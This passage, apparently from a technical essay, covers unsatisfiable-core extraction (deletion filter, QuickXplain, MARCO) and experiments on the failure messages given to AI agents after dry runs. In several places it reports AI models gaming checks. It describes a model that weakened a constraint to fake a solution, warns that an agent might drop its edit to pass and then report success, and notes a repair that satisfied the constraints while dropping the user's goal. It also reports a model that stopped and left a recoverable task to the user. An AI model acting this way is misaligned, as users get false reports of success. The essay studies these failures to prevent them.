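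In the running example, the base requires that r and m are whole numbers, m is between 1 and 8, and the service runs in one region. The other six constraints, E1, E2 and R1 to R4, contain exactly two minimal cores: the *region conflict* {E2, R4} and the *memory conflict* {E1, R1, R2}. Only the region conflict is a smallest core. All six constraints together are also an unsat core, but a less useful one because it includes R3, which is in neither conflict.

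Researchers usually call a minimal core a minimal unsatisfiable subset, or MUS. *Fast, Flexible MUS Enumeration* (Liffiton, Previti and colleagues, 2015) notes that it is called an irreducible inconsistent subsystem in operations research.

### Labelling the edits

The present state satisfies R1 to R4, so the rules don't conflict with one another, and every core must include at least one edit. But a solver can report an edit only if it is a labeled constraint. If the software writes r = 3 into the base instead, the solver treats it as a fact and reports R1 and R2 as the conflict, which wrongly suggests that these rules contradict each other.

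One way to label the constraints is to give each one a *selector*, an extra true-or-false variable that switches it on or off:

1. Write each edit as a condition on the new state. E1 becomes "r = 3" and E2 becomes "the region is eu-2".
2. Attach a selector to every edit and every rule. For E1, the solver receives "either s1 is false or r = 3".
3. Ask the solver for values that work with all the selectors true.
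4. If there are none, the solver returns a list of selectors that can't all be true. Translate these back into the names of the edits and rules.

The choice of base affects the result.

| Base | Constraints that can be switched off | Minimal cores |
|---|---|---|
| possible values of r, m and the region | E1, E2, R1 to R4 | {E2, R4} and {E1, R1, R2} |
| the same, plus R1 to R4 | E1, E2 | {E1} and {E2} |
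| the same possible values, plus m = 4 | E1, E2, R1 to R4 | {E2, R4} and {E1, R2} |

Putting the rules in the base gives short cores that omit the rule the agent broke. Fixing m at 4 makes sense if another team controls the memory, but it hides that no other value of m would help. A third option is to label "m stays at 4" as a separate constraint. The solver can then find three conflicts: the region conflict, the memory conflict, and one between E1, R2 and the current value of m.

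A core is also less informative when one label covers many constraints. In *From Errors to Proofs*, Sarkar (2026) extracts minimal cores from constraint programs written by language models. One program scheduled six workers over five days, and its core had seven members: the staffing requirement for the last day and a separate limit for each worker. Another had to colour four mutually adjacent points with three colours, and its core had one member, a general rule that neighbours must differ. Both cores are minimal, but the second does not identify which neighbours are the problem, because its single label covers every pair.

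For the same reason, R1 to R4 should have separate labels rather than one called "service policy". Edits that make sense only together should share a label. If a proposal renames a database column and updates the program that reads it, testing one edit without the other would produce a failure unrelated to the proposal. Guthmann and colleagues call a core made of such groups a group minimal core.

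### The deletion filter

The simplest way to find a minimal core is deletion filtering, which Sarkar uses. It removes each constraint in turn, checks whether the remaining constraints still conflict, and puts the constraint back if they don't. This takes one check per constraint.

Here a *check* means one call to the solver. The following run takes the constraints in the order E1, E2, R1, R2, R3, R4.

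| Check | Try removing | Constraints left | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | E1 | E2, R1, R2, R3, R4 | unsatisfiable | drop E1 |
| 2 | E2 | R1, R2, R3, R4 | satisfiable | keep E2 |
| 3 | R1 | E2, R2, R3, R4 | unsatisfiable | drop R1 |
| 4 | R2 | E2, R3, R4 | unsatisfiable | drop R2 |
| 5 | R3 | E2, R4 | unsatisfiable | drop R3 |
| 6 | R4 | E2 | satisfiable | keep R4 |

The result is the region conflict, {E2, R4}. In the reverse order, the same method finds the memory conflict, {E1, R1, R2}:

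| Check | Try removing | Constraints left | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | R4 | E1, E2, R1, R2, R3 | unsatisfiable | drop R4 |
| 2 | R3 | E1, E2, R1, R2 | unsatisfiable | drop R3 |
| 3 | R2 | E1, E2, R1 | satisfiable | keep R2 |
| 4 | R1 | E1, E2, R2 | satisfiable | keep R1 |
| 5 | E2 | E1, R1, R2 | unsatisfiable | drop E2 |
| 6 | E1 | R1, R2 | satisfiable | keep E1 |

Each result is a minimal core. The filter drops a constraint only when the others still conflict, so the final set conflicts too. It keeps a constraint only when removing it makes the current set satisfiable. The final set is a subset of that current set, so by monotonicity, removing the constraint from the final set also makes it satisfiable.

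The order matters because both conflicts are present at the start. If the filter tests E1 first, removing it breaks the memory conflict, but the region conflict keeps the set unsatisfiable, so the filter drops E1 permanently and can no longer find the memory conflict. If it tests R4 first, it loses the region conflict instead. In general, the filter keeps the first constraint it tests only if every core contains it, so it tends to report conflicts among the constraints it tests last.

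An agent that receives only the core {E2, R4} may withdraw E2 and expect its proposal to pass. The next dry run then fails with {E1, R1, R2}, a conflict that was already present in the first run. In this respect, one core gives the agent less information than ground evaluation, which listed both R2 and R4 as false the first time.

The software can look for another conflict without waiting for the agent. It removes every member of the core it has found and checks whether the rest can be satisfied. Removing E2 and R4 leaves E1, R1, R2 and R3, which are unsatisfiable together, and a second run of the filter finds the memory conflict.

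This shortcut misses conflicts that share a member. Liffiton and colleagues use an example with four constraints: (1) a is true, (2) a is false, (3) if a is true then so is b, and (4) b is false. The minimal cores are {1, 2} and {1, 3, 4}. Setting aside 1 and 2 leaves 3 and 4, which are satisfiable, so the shortcut never finds {1, 3, 4}.

The software can skip some checks because the answer is already available. For example, check 2 in the first run tests whether R1 to R4 can all hold, and the present state shows that they can. The software can also save the values from every satisfiable check and try them on later sets before calling the solver.

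### QuickXplain

The deletion filter needs 238 checks for 238 constraints, even if only three of them conflict. QuickXplain, which Ulrich Junker proposed in 2004, can discard many constraints with one check. *Understanding the QuickXPlain Algorithm* (Rodler, 2020) explains the algorithm step by step and proves that it works.

The user lists the constraints from most to least important. QuickXplain then works as follows:

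1. Split the list into a first half and a second half.
2. Check the first half together with the base. If they conflict, discard the second half.
3. If they don't, add the first half to the base for now, and use the same procedure to find which members of the second half the conflict needs.
4. Take the first half out of the base again and put in the members just found. Use the same procedure to find which members of the first half the conflict needs.
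5. Combine the members found in both halves.

When only one constraint remains in a list and the base is satisfiable without it, that constraint belongs to the core. The first half of the list E1, E2, R1, R2, R3, R4 is E1, E2 and R1.

| Check | Constraints tested with the base | Result | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | E1, E2, R1 | satisfiable | the conflict needs something from R2, R3 and R4 |
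| 2 | E1, E2, R1, R2 | unsatisfiable | keep R2, discard R3 and R4 |
| 3 | R2 | satisfiable | the conflict needs something from E1, E2 and R1 |
| 4 | R2, E1 | satisfiable | it needs E2, R1 or both |
| 5 | R2, E1, E2 | satisfiable | keep R1 |
| 6 | R2, E1, R1 | unsatisfiable | discard E2 |
| 7 | R2, R1 | satisfiable | keep E1 |

QuickXplain finds the memory conflict in seven checks, one more than the deletion filter. Discarding blocks of constraints saves little when there are only six.

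With the same order, the deletion filter returned the region conflict because it first tests removing constraints at the beginning of the list, whereas QuickXplain drops those at the end where it can. Listing the most important constraints first for QuickXplain and last for the deletion filter therefore favors a conflict among them. Switching methods without reversing the list can change which conflict the agent receives.

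For a core of k constraints among n, QuickXplain needs at most 2k log₂(n/k) + 2k checks. The formula comes from counting how often it splits a list, assuming for simplicity that n and k are powers of two:

- QuickXplain splits only lists that contribute at least one member to the core.
- The number of splits is largest if the members of the core separate as early as possible. It takes k − 1 splits to put each member in a list of its own.
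- Each of those k lists then has n/k constraints and needs log₂(n/k) more splits to shrink to one.
- Every split produces two halves, and each half needs at most one check. This gives 2(k − 1) + 2k log₂(n/k) checks.
- One more check at the start confirms that there is a conflict at all, so the total stays within the bound.

For n = 238 and k = 3, log₂(238/3) is about 6.31. The bound is 6 × 6.31 + 6, or about 43.9, so QuickXplain needs at most 43 checks, compared with 238 for the deletion filter. If each check took 2 seconds, QuickXplain would take less than a minute and a half, and the deletion filter would take almost 8 minutes.

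QuickXplain's advantage shrinks as the core grows. For 238 constraints, its bound exceeds 238 checks once the core has 30 members, although it may need fewer. QuickXplain is therefore the better choice when conflicts are small, as they probably are in most proposals with a few edits.

When each check is slow, running several at once can produce the answer sooner. In *Explanations for over-constrained problems using QuickXPlain with speculative executions*, Vidal, Felfernig and colleagues start checks before knowing whether QuickXplain will need their results, so some checks turn out to be unnecessary.

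### Finding all the conflicts

The deletion filter and QuickXplain each return one core. Liffiton and colleagues describe MARCO, an algorithm that lists every core. It keeps a *map*, a separate logical formula that records which sets of constraints MARCO has already determined to be satisfiable or unsatisfiable.

1. Choose a set that the map does not yet cover and that can't be enlarged without becoming a set the map does cover.
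2. Check whether the set is satisfiable.
3. If it is unsatisfiable, shrink it to a minimal core with any suitable method, such as the deletion filter. Every set that contains this core is also unsatisfiable, so mark all of them in the map.
4. If it is satisfiable, the constraints left out form a minimal correction set. Every smaller set within the satisfiable one is also satisfiable, so mark all of those.
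5. Repeat until the map covers every set.

In the running example, MARCO starts with all six constraints and might shrink them to {E2, R4}. No later set may contain both E2 and R4, so MARCO might next leave out R4 and find the conflict {E1, R1, R2}. After that, each set it tries must omit at least one member of each conflict. Six sets of the largest possible size do this, and all are satisfiable. After eight rounds, MARCO has found both minimal cores and all six minimal correction sets, and the map covers all 64 possible sets.

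Listing every minimal core is often infeasible for larger problems. Six constraints can have at most 20 minimal cores, but the limit for 238 constraints is more than 10⁷⁰. Real rules produce far fewer, but can still produce too many to list.

Liffiton and colleagues tested MARCO on 300 unsatisfiable formulas from a solver competition, with between 70 and 16 million constraints, and allowed one hour for each. No algorithm listed every core for more than 30 of them. MARCO found at least two cores for 235 formulas, while the best older method did so for only 58. That method was a variant of CAMUS, which computes correction sets first and derives the cores from them.

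For about 20 formulas, CAMUS found more cores than MARCO within the hour, and for some of these it produced millions before MARCO had finished its first. But the first few cores matter more to an agent than later ones, and MARCO usually produces them at a steady rate. A dry run can set a time limit for MARCO and report whether the list of cores is complete.

Developers can use the version of MARCO included in CPMpy, a Python library for constraint problems. It takes "hard" constraints, which always apply, and "soft" constraints, which it may switch off. It can return both cores and correction sets.

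### From conflicts to possible fixes

A correction set must contain at least one constraint from every minimal core. Otherwise, removing it would leave an entire core in place, and the remaining constraints would still be unsatisfiable. Conversely, removing any set that contains a constraint from every minimal core leaves no core intact, so the remaining constraints are satisfiable. A set that shares at least one member with every set in a collection is called a *hitting set* of that collection. The minimal correction sets are therefore the minimal hitting sets of the minimal cores.

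The region conflict has two constraints and the memory conflict has three, with none in common. Each minimal correction set contains one constraint from each conflict, so there are 2 × 3 = 6 such sets.

| Give up | State that becomes possible |
|---|---|
| E1 and E2 | one or two replicas with at least 4 GB each, in eu-1 |
| E1 and R4 | one or two replicas with at least 4 GB each, in eu-2 |
| R1 and E2 | three replicas with at most 3 GB each, in eu-1 |
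| R1 and R4 | three replicas with at most 3 GB each, in eu-2 |
| R2 and E2 | three replicas with at least 4 GB each, in eu-1 |
| R2 and R4 | three replicas with at least 4 GB each, in eu-2 |

An agent that has no authority to relax rules can use only the first row. The other rows require a decision from whoever is responsible for the rules involved. R3 doesn't appear in the table, so raising the replica limit would not help.

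Multiplying the sizes of the cores gives the number of minimal correction sets only when the cores share no constraints. In Liffiton and colleagues' example, the cores {1, 2} and {1, 3, 4} share constraint 1. Removing it resolves both conflicts, so there are only three minimal correction sets: {1}, {2, 3} and {2, 4}.

The relation comes from research on diagnosing faulty equipment. In *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, Reiter (1987) considers a system whose behaviour contradicts its description. A *conflict set* is a set of parts that cannot all be working, given the observed behaviour. A *diagnosis* is a minimal set of parts whose failure would explain that behaviour. Reiter proved that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the conflict sets.

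Reiter's example is a five-gate circuit that adds binary digits, and both of its outputs are wrong for one input. This means that the two exclusive-OR gates, X1 and X2, can't both be working, and that X1, the AND gate A2 and the OR gate O1 can't all be working. The minimal hitting sets are {X1}, {X2, A2} and {X2, O1}, which are the three diagnoses. A fault in X1 alone would explain both wrong outputs, but a fault in X2 would explain them only if A2 or O1 were also faulty.

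Reiter also gave an algorithm for computing the diagnoses. Greiner, Smith and Wilkerson later showed that it could miss some of them under certain conditions, and published a corrected version. The error did not affect the theorem.

The relation also holds in reverse. As *Efficiently Explaining CSPs with Unsatisfiable Subset Optimization* (2021) explains, the minimal cores are the minimal hitting sets of the minimal correction sets, which helps in finding a smallest core. No single constraint appears in all six rows of the table above, so no core can have just one member. Every row contains E2 or R4, and these two constraints cannot be satisfied together, so {E2, R4} is a smallest core.

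In *Computing Smallest MUSes of Quantified Boolean Formulas*, Niskanen, Mustonen and colleagues turn this reasoning into an algorithm that doesn't need all the correction sets in advance. It collects some of them and computes the smallest set that hits them all. The size of that set is a lower limit on the size of any core, and the smallest core found so far gives an upper limit. The algorithm adds correction sets until the two limits meet.

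### What solvers return

With minimisation left off, Z3 might correctly return E2, R3 and R4 for the running example. A developer can get a minimised core as follows:

1. Switch on the setting "unsat_core", so that Z3 keeps track of the labels.
2. Switch on "smt.core.minimize" for problems that involve arithmetic, such as this one, or "sat.core.minimize" for purely true-or-false problems.
3. Pass the labels to Z3 as *assumptions*. The core that it returns is always a subset of these.

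Other solvers may not guarantee a minimal core. Guthmann and colleagues found that MathSAT had an option that made a core smaller, but not necessarily minimal.

The software can run the deletion filter on the core that any solver returns. If Z3 returns 10 of 238 constraints, the filter needs only 10 more checks, fewer than the upper bound for QuickXplain on the whole list. But the solver has already narrowed the choice of conflict, so the order of the list affects the result only within those 10 constraints, and a more important conflict elsewhere may go unreported.

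The amount of computation a check takes depends on the type of constraint. Even for formulas with only true-or-false variables, some questions about cores are harder to answer than others.

| Question | Worst-case complexity |
|---|---|
| Are these constraints satisfiable? | NP-complete |
| Is this set a minimal core? | Dᵖ-complete |
| Is there a core with at most p members? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Does this constraint belong to any minimal core? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

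A problem is in NP if a computer can quickly confirm a correct "yes" answer, in this case by testing the proposed values. Dᵖ combines two kinds of question. Showing that a set is a minimal core requires showing both that the whole set is unsatisfiable and that removing any one member makes it satisfiable. As far as anyone knows, Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems would remain hard even with a solver that answered every satisfiability question instantly. Niskanen and colleagues give the results for minimal and small cores, and *QBF as an Alternative to Courcelle's Theorem* (2018) gives the result for membership.

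So it is reasonable to request a minimal core by default, since this takes at most one check per constraint, but not a smallest core. Determining whether E2 is part of any conflict can also be much harder than it looks. It is more practical to test whether E2 is compatible with all the rules when it is the only edit, which takes a single check. In the running example, both edits fail this test. If each edit passes alone but the proposal fails, the conflict involves a combination of edits.

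### When a check runs out of time

A solver may return "unknown" when the deletion filter tests whether a constraint can be removed. Keeping that constraint is safe because the remaining set still conflicts, although it may include a constraint that isn't necessary for the conflict.

Suppose check 3 of the first run times out, so the filter keeps R1. The other checks still remove R2 and R3, leaving {E2, R1, R4}, which is an unsat core but not a minimal one. The filter can retry removing R1 at the end, when only E2 and R4 are left to check and the check is probably easier. If that times out too, the report should state that R1 may be unnecessary.

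Treating "unknown" as unsatisfiable is much worse. If check 2 timed out and the filter dropped E2, only R1 to R4 would be left. These are satisfiable, so removing any one of them would also leave a satisfiable set, and the filter would keep all four. It would then report a conflict among four rules that the present state satisfies. QuickXplain should likewise treat a set as satisfiable when its check returns "unknown", and go on splitting the list.

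Removing a constraint can also make a check harder. E1 fixes r at 3, so R2 is a simple limit on 3m. Once E1 is removed, R2 multiplies two unknown numbers. This is manageable here because m has only eight possible values, but no general method can decide every problem that multiplies unbounded integer variables. Giving every number a realistic range in the base makes timeouts less likely.

### When the check is a test suite

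A test suite can help find which edits cause a failure, but it can't show that no state would pass, because it runs on only one concrete state.

The methods above need only a way to check whether a set of constraints is satisfiable, which *Hypergraph Neural Networks Accelerate MUS Enumeration* (2026) calls an oracle. They don't need to examine what each constraint contains. For a test suite, the software can instead check whether the tests pass with a given set of edits. Each check requires a dry run that applies only those edits to a fresh copy. Programmers call this approach delta debugging.

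If the startup check fails after E1 and E2, the software removes E1 and tests E2 alone. If the check still fails, E1 isn't needed to cause the failure. The software then removes E2 as well, and if the service starts, it can report that E2 conflicts with the startup check. For a proposal with 20 edits, the deletion filter needs 20 dry runs, while QuickXplain needs at most 10 if a single edit causes the failure.

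Test failures are not always monotone, however, and the proofs for both methods depend on that property. Consider a proposal with three edits:

- A renames a database column.
- B makes the program read the column under its new name.
- C introduces a mistake in the price calculation.

With all three changes, the price test fails because of C. Suppose the deletion filter tries to remove A, then C, then B. Without A, the program can't find the renamed column, so the test still fails and the filter drops A. It then tries to remove C, but B alone fails for the same reason, so the filter drops C too. Removing B leaves no changes, so the test passes and the filter keeps B. It reports B as the only cause, although A and B work together.

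Giving A and B the same label prevents this. The filter then tests C alone, gets the same wrong price, and correctly identifies C as the cause. If nobody knows which edits depend on each other, the software can compare error messages and count only the original error as a failure. It treats any other error as "unknown", so the filter keeps the edit it was trying to remove. In this example, the filter would keep all three edits, which include the real cause but are not a minimal set.

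A single random test failure can also make the filter drop an edit that it should have kept, and the final set may then pass. A test that fails at random in 5% of runs has about a 64% chance of doing so at least once in 20 runs. The software should therefore check that the final set fails repeatedly, and that it passes repeatedly when any one edit is removed. For a final set of three edits, one round of these checks takes four more dry runs.

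## What to tell the agent when a dry run fails

After finding the conflict, the software still has to decide how much of it to pass on to the agent. For E1 and E2, it could send any of these messages:

- "The dry run failed."
- "R2 and R4 are false."
- "R2 is false because r × m is 12 and the limit is 10. R4 is false because the region is eu-2."
- "E1, R1 and R2 cannot all hold together. Nor can E2 and R4."
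- "You can have two replicas with 4 or 5 gigabytes each, or one with 4 to 8, in eu-1."

The last two take the most work because they require a solver or a search through the possible values. The experiments on whether such messages help used puzzles, games, proofs and planning problems, not copies of production systems, so they are indirect evidence for dry runs.

### A bare failure or a minimal core

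Sarkar compared the first kind of message with the fourth. A language model translated 77 problems, such as work rosters and seating plans, into constraint programs, and a solver looked for a solution. If the solver found none, the model could revise its program up to three times. In one version of the experiment, the model was told only that the solver had found no solution, while in the other it received a minimal core of the constraints it had written. Fourteen of the problems had no solution, and the right response was to say so. The table shows how many times each model presented a solution anyway.

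| Model | Answering directly, without a solver | After a bare failure message | After a minimal core |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma4 (31 billion parameters) | 3 of 14 | 0 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| deepseek-v3.2 | 0 of 14 | 11 of 14 | 1 of 14 |

Deepseek-v3.2 invented no solutions when it answered directly, so the bare failure message seems to have caused it to invent them. In the colouring problem with four mutually adjacent points and only three colours, the model weakened its rule that neighbours must differ after receiving the bare message, and the solver returned a colouring in which two neighbours matched. After seeing the core, the model left the rule unchanged, and the system correctly reported that the problem was infeasible.

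However, the message with the core also told the model to leave the program unchanged "if the problem is genuinely infeasible", and the bare message did not. In the colouring problem, the core was just the rule about neighbours, which gave the model little new information, so the permission to leave the program unchanged may have mattered more. Testing a third message with the permission but no core would separate the two effects.

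The permission could also do harm if a model translates a solvable problem wrongly and then gives up on it. Sarkar reports overall accuracy only for gemma4, which got 65 of the 77 problems right without repair, 68 with bare messages and 69 with cores. For deepseek-v3.2, it is unclear whether inventing fewer solutions also meant abandoning more solvable problems.

In a dry run, the agent normally cannot weaken R1 to R4, because someone else owns them. But it can drop E1, get a pass and report the task as complete. Reporting only "fail" might encourage this, since dropping the edit is the quickest way to pass.

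Vasileiou, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Extracting Verified Action Theories from Informal Specifications via Explanation-Guided Refinement*, found a large benefit from explaining failures to a stronger model, GPT-5.2. The model wrote rules for six small worlds, such as one in which a robot stacks blocks, from descriptions that the researchers had deliberately corrupted. Correct rules had to allow ten tasks and rule out ten others. When a task came out wrong, GPT-5.2 received either a plain notice of which task had failed or an explanation built from a minimal core. For example, a core could show that one rule takes a block off the table when the robot picks it up, while another lets the robot stack only blocks that are on the table.

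The researchers tried each world with three levels of corruption, for 18 settings in total. GPT-5.2 arrived at fully correct rules in 15 settings with cores and in 3 with plain notices. With plain notices, it usually ended up with rules so strict that they blocked all ten tasks they should have allowed.

The explanations in that experiment ended with the statement that at least one of the listed constraints was incorrect. This was true because the model had written the rules and the tasks were known to be right. In a dry run, the rules are usually right and the proposed change is wrong. A core shows that its members conflict but not which one should change, so the same statement would lead the agent to question R2 when it should reconsider E1.

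Cores made no visible difference in a smaller test. In *LLMs for Debugging unsatisfiable Forge Specifications*, Prenovitz planted bugs in short specifications written in Forge, a teaching language for describing systems, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 try to find them with and without a core. Claude fixed some bugs only with a core and others only without one, and nothing in its responses suggested that the core was the reason. The specifications were short enough for Claude to read in full, and the cores were just line and column numbers. A core is probably more useful to an agent that faces 238 rules than to one with few enough rules to read easily.

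### Observed values and permitted alternatives

A message can also include the values that broke the rule. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) tested this on a model answering questions about which actions a machine must take under written requirements. A solver checked the answers, and the model could revise the wrong ones.

| Feedback after a wrong answer | Final accuracy |
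|---|---|
| none | 55.4% |
| a general statement that the answer was wrong | 58.5% |
| the requirements it violated | 80.0% |
| the requirements, plus a concrete situation in which the answer violates them | 98.5% |

Naming the requirements and giving the concrete situation each improved accuracy by about 20 points. A dry run can supply the concrete situation without extra work, since ground evaluation has already read the values from the copy.

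An experiment in *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (Ray and Goyal, 2026) seems at first to point the other way. Two fairly small models played 50 text adventure games, each with three rooms and a goal that took two steps. The model submitted a plan of up to four commands. If the game rejected a command, the model received a message and tried again, up to a total of four attempts.

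| Message after a rejected command | Games won by Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Games won by Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| the game's own error message | 14 | 8 |
| the command's position and text | 18 | 9 |
| position, text and valid alternatives, in prose | 35 | 29 |
| position, text and valid alternatives, in JSON | 36 | 29 |

The models won no more games with JSON, a text format with named fields, than with prose, but they needed about 10% fewer attempts. Most of the improvement came from the alternatives. The position and the observed value hardly helped, probably because the observed value was the model's own command, which was already in the prompt. The concrete situations in the requirements experiment, by contrast, were new to the model. In E1, the agent already knows that r is 3 but may not know that m is 4, so m is the value to report.

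Extra attempts are of little use to an agent that learns nothing from its failures. Ray and Goyal also varied the number of attempts in a subset of 15 games. When the two models received the game's own error message, they won 4 and 2 games, whether they had four attempts or eight. When given alternatives, Llama won 9 games with four attempts and 11 with eight.

Alternatives probably help more in these games than they would in real configurations. When the goal is only two steps away, a list of valid commands may contain the winning one. The list also shows how the game names things. In one game, the model had written "take spork", and the list contained "take spork from type 4 chest". Each list had at most 12 commands, in the game's own order, and the researchers did not test longer or ranked lists. A real configuration can have millions of permitted states, so a dry run would normally give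 ranges or the permitted states closest to the proposal. The running example has only seven permitted states with at least one replica, so one sentence can cover them all.

### Suggesting only what the agent can do

A suggested fix can make matters worse if the agent can't carry it out. Xu and Wu (2026), in *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, examined 3,001 error messages from 150 tool servers. Of these, 949 suggested a next step, and half of those steps depended on something about the caller that the server had no way to detect, such as whether the caller had a terminal. Xu and Wu then gave five OpenAI models tasks in which a tool call failed, and varied the error message. The models could use only the tools they were given, and had no terminal, browser or clock.

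When a login had expired, the agents recovered in 82% of trials if the message stated only the cause, and in 84% if it also named the login tool. Recovery fell to 45% when the message added an instruction to run a terminal command. GPT-6 Astra, the largest of the newest models, fell from 75% to 6%. It usually stopped and left the repair to the user, even though it had the login tool. Older models more often ignored the command and logged in. Xu and Wu suggest that newer models follow written instructions more literally, which would make careless suggestions more harmful as models improve.

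More information did not always help. After the message "Operation failed.", the agents recovered from a rate limit in 59% of trials, because many of them tried again. When the message mentioned the rate limit, only 5% recovered. The recovery rate was 6% with "Wait before retrying." and 88% when the message named the call to repeat. The repeated call always worked immediately in this experiment, which real rate limits don't guarantee, but an undetermined verdict creates a similar situation. If the startup check ran out of time, "The check timed out" may lead the agent to stop, so the message should name the tool to call again and the longer time limit to use.

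The wording of the error message hardly mattered when the mistake was in the agent's own call, such as a missing field. In those cases, the recovery rate stayed within four points of the rate after the message "Operation failed." Rereading the call is enough to find a missing field, but not to discover a limit on total memory that the agent has never seen.

### Explaining the conflict or checking again

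If an organisation has to choose between better explanations and more dry runs, an older experiment suggests starting with the dry runs. Hao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools*, had GPT-4 plan trips with the help of the solver Z3. When a request was infeasible, the system worked as follows:

1. Z3 returned the constraints in conflict, such as a missing flight.
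2. GPT-4 looked up further information and suggested a change, such as another destination.
3. A simulated user accepted the change or refused it and explained why.
4. GPT-4 revised the constraints, and Z3 checked them again.

The system could repeat this up to ten times. The researchers tested it on 39 infeasible requests for Christmas trips and 12 from an existing benchmark. One simulated user agreed to everything, and each of the others refused to change one thing, such as the budget. The table gives the average share of requests that ended in a feasible plan.

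| Version of the system | 39 Christmas trips | 12 benchmark trips |
|---|---|---|
| complete | 78.6% | 85.0% |
| without the solver's reasons | 63.7% | 80.0% |
| without the solver | 25.2% | 25.0% |

Removing the reasons lowered scores by 14.9 and 5.0 points. The 5.0-point drop is only 3 of 60 runs (five simulated users for each of 12 requests). Removing the solver lowered scores by 53.4 and 60.0 points, but the version without a solver also had only one round, since there was nothing to check a revised request against. These larger drops therefore reflect the loss of both the checking and nine more rounds.

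Even so, GPT-4 usually found a feasible plan without being told why earlier ones had failed, provided it could check and try again. This makes sense for these requests, because 27 of the 39 Christmas trips were infeasible for more than one reason, so a single fix, however well explained, would have left most of them infeasible.

For the user who refused to change the budget, the reasons made almost no difference: GPT-4 solved 23 of the 39 requests with them and 24 without. Perhaps the reasons often involved the budget, which this user would not change. When users who could refuse explained their refusals, success was about 6 points higher on the Christmas trips and 12 points higher on the benchmark trips than when they only said no. In a dry run, a list of the rules that nobody will relax would save the agent from learning about them one refusal at a time.

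A factory planning system shows why one core may not be enough. *An LLM-Based Assistance System for Intuitive and Flexible Capability-Based Planning* (Vieira da Silva, König and Gehlhoff, 2026) describes an assistant that turns production requests into steps for particular machines. If a request is infeasible, a language model reads the solver's core and proposes a change, which a person has to approve. One request specified a product depth of 2 millimetres, where the drilling module accepts 5 to 10, and also named a station that didn't match the conveyor. The core for the second conflict appeared only after the first was repaired. E1 and E2 would produce the same surprise if the agent received only the region conflict.

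That request also shows that a repair can satisfy every constraint and still fail the user. In two of five repeats, the model proposed setting the destination of the transport step to the station where it started. This made the constraints consistent, but nothing had to be moved any more, so the planner dropped the transport step that the user had asked for. The researchers reported success for all five of their adaptation scenarios, but they counted a scenario as a success if the system made the change and found a feasible plan. A plan without the transport step would have met that criterion. The failure message should therefore restate the user's goal, so that the agent can check whether a repair still achieves it.

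Prenovitz also found that retrying helped Claude debug a Forge specification when a core did not. The specification contained two independent bugs. Claude missed them when asked for a single answer, but found both in two rounds when told to run its fix and try again if necessary. Both results were the same with and without a core.

### Repairing the proposal or starting afresh

An agent that succeeds after feedback might have succeeded anyway by trying again. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, tested this with small programming models on 378 short Python tasks. A model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 56.6% of them at the first attempt. With up to eight retries, it reached 68.8% when each retry showed its failed program and the test output, and 74.9% when each retry showed only the original task. With 7 billion parameters, the two methods were practically equal, at 81.0% and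 82.0%.

When the models saw their own failed program, they returned a nearly identical one in 33% to 68% of retries, compared with 2% to 14% when they started from scratch.

In *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, Li and Li (2026) separated the effect of the failed attempt from that of the error message. Two models wrote mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which software can check every step. Each model had four attempts at each problem, all with the same prompt.

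| What the prompt added to the problem | Solved by Qwen3.6-27B (of 167) | Solved by DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B (of 137) |
|---|---|---|
| an instruction to write a correct proof | 45 | 34 |
| the instruction and a notice that an earlier attempt had failed | 33 | 35 |
| the notice and the failed proof | 18 | 14 |
| the notice and the error message | 41 | 30 |
| the notice, the failed proof and the error message | 40 | 12 |

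Each model did much worse when shown its own failed proof. For Qwen, adding the error message offset the drop, mostly because it pointed out outdated syntax in the proof. But no form of feedback beat the plain instruction. When the prompt left out the failed proof, an error message from an unrelated problem worked about as well as the correct one, so the models were getting little from the correct message's content.

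Letting an agent write its own notes on why it failed does not reliably help it on the next try. *VRL-Bench* (2026) gave agents six tries at tasks such as filling in forms and finding products in a simulated shop. It compared three methods that use such notes, and none beat retrying without memory in every combination of model and environment.

Feedback worked better than independent restarts on one task in a recent study. In *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems*, Arya, Mora and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Haiku 5.5 to write rules for steering a robot through a grid with a moving obstacle. The robot sometimes slips sideways, so a rule can look safe and still cause too many collisions. A program calculated the probabilities and reported where the robot was most likely to fail, which rule had applied there and how risky each possible move was.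 With this feedback, the final rules met all the requirements on 91.3% of new random grids, compared with 77.0% for independent restarts using about the same number of model calls. On a task based on a Mars rover, both methods reached 100%.

The results may differ because the model could have worked out some of the answers alone. In the programming and proof tasks, the prompt contained everything the model needed, and a fresh attempt had a fair chance of finding the answer. In the robot task, the collision probabilities required a long calculation that the model could not easily do. Most failed dry runs are probably more like the robot task. If the user asks for three replicas and the agent doesn't know about R2, it will propose r = 3 every time it starts again.

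Another experiment suggests that the agent can use the information without revising the failed attempt. In *Verifier-guided discovery of exact high-order mimetic operators with large language models* (2026), a model wrote programs for a problem in numerical mathematics. A verifier accepted 66 of 120 programs when the model received full measurements as feedback, and 20 of 120 when it had no record of earlier programs. After a failure, the model did about equally well whether it refined the failed program (20 of 42 accepted) or wrote a new one (25 of 55).

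The software can therefore keep the conflict in the agent's context and shorten the failed attempt. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), a study of small models that repeat calls they have just seen fail, replaces the failed call with a one-line notice containing the tool's name, the kind of error, and a statement that the call is not repeatable. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) describes a similar method, which replaces the failed call and its result in the conversation with a note containing guidance. For E1, the note could be "r = 3 is impossible while R1 and R2 hold". This is enough to stop the agent from proposing r = 3 again, and it leaves no long plan for the agent to copy.

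Copying may matter less for the strongest current models. In Verma's experiments, the penalty for seeing a failed program shrank as the models' first attempts got better. A large proposal with one small fault is also worth keeping, since rewriting 20 correct edits to fix one could introduce new mistakes. A sensible rule is to let the agent repair its proposal once or twice, then have it start over with the known conflicts but without its old proposals.

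### A template for the failure message

Suppose the user asked for three replicas in eu-2, and the agent has a tool called request_exception that sends a request to the owner of a rule. After the dry run of E1 and E2, the software could send this:

| Part of the message | Content for the running example |
|---|---|
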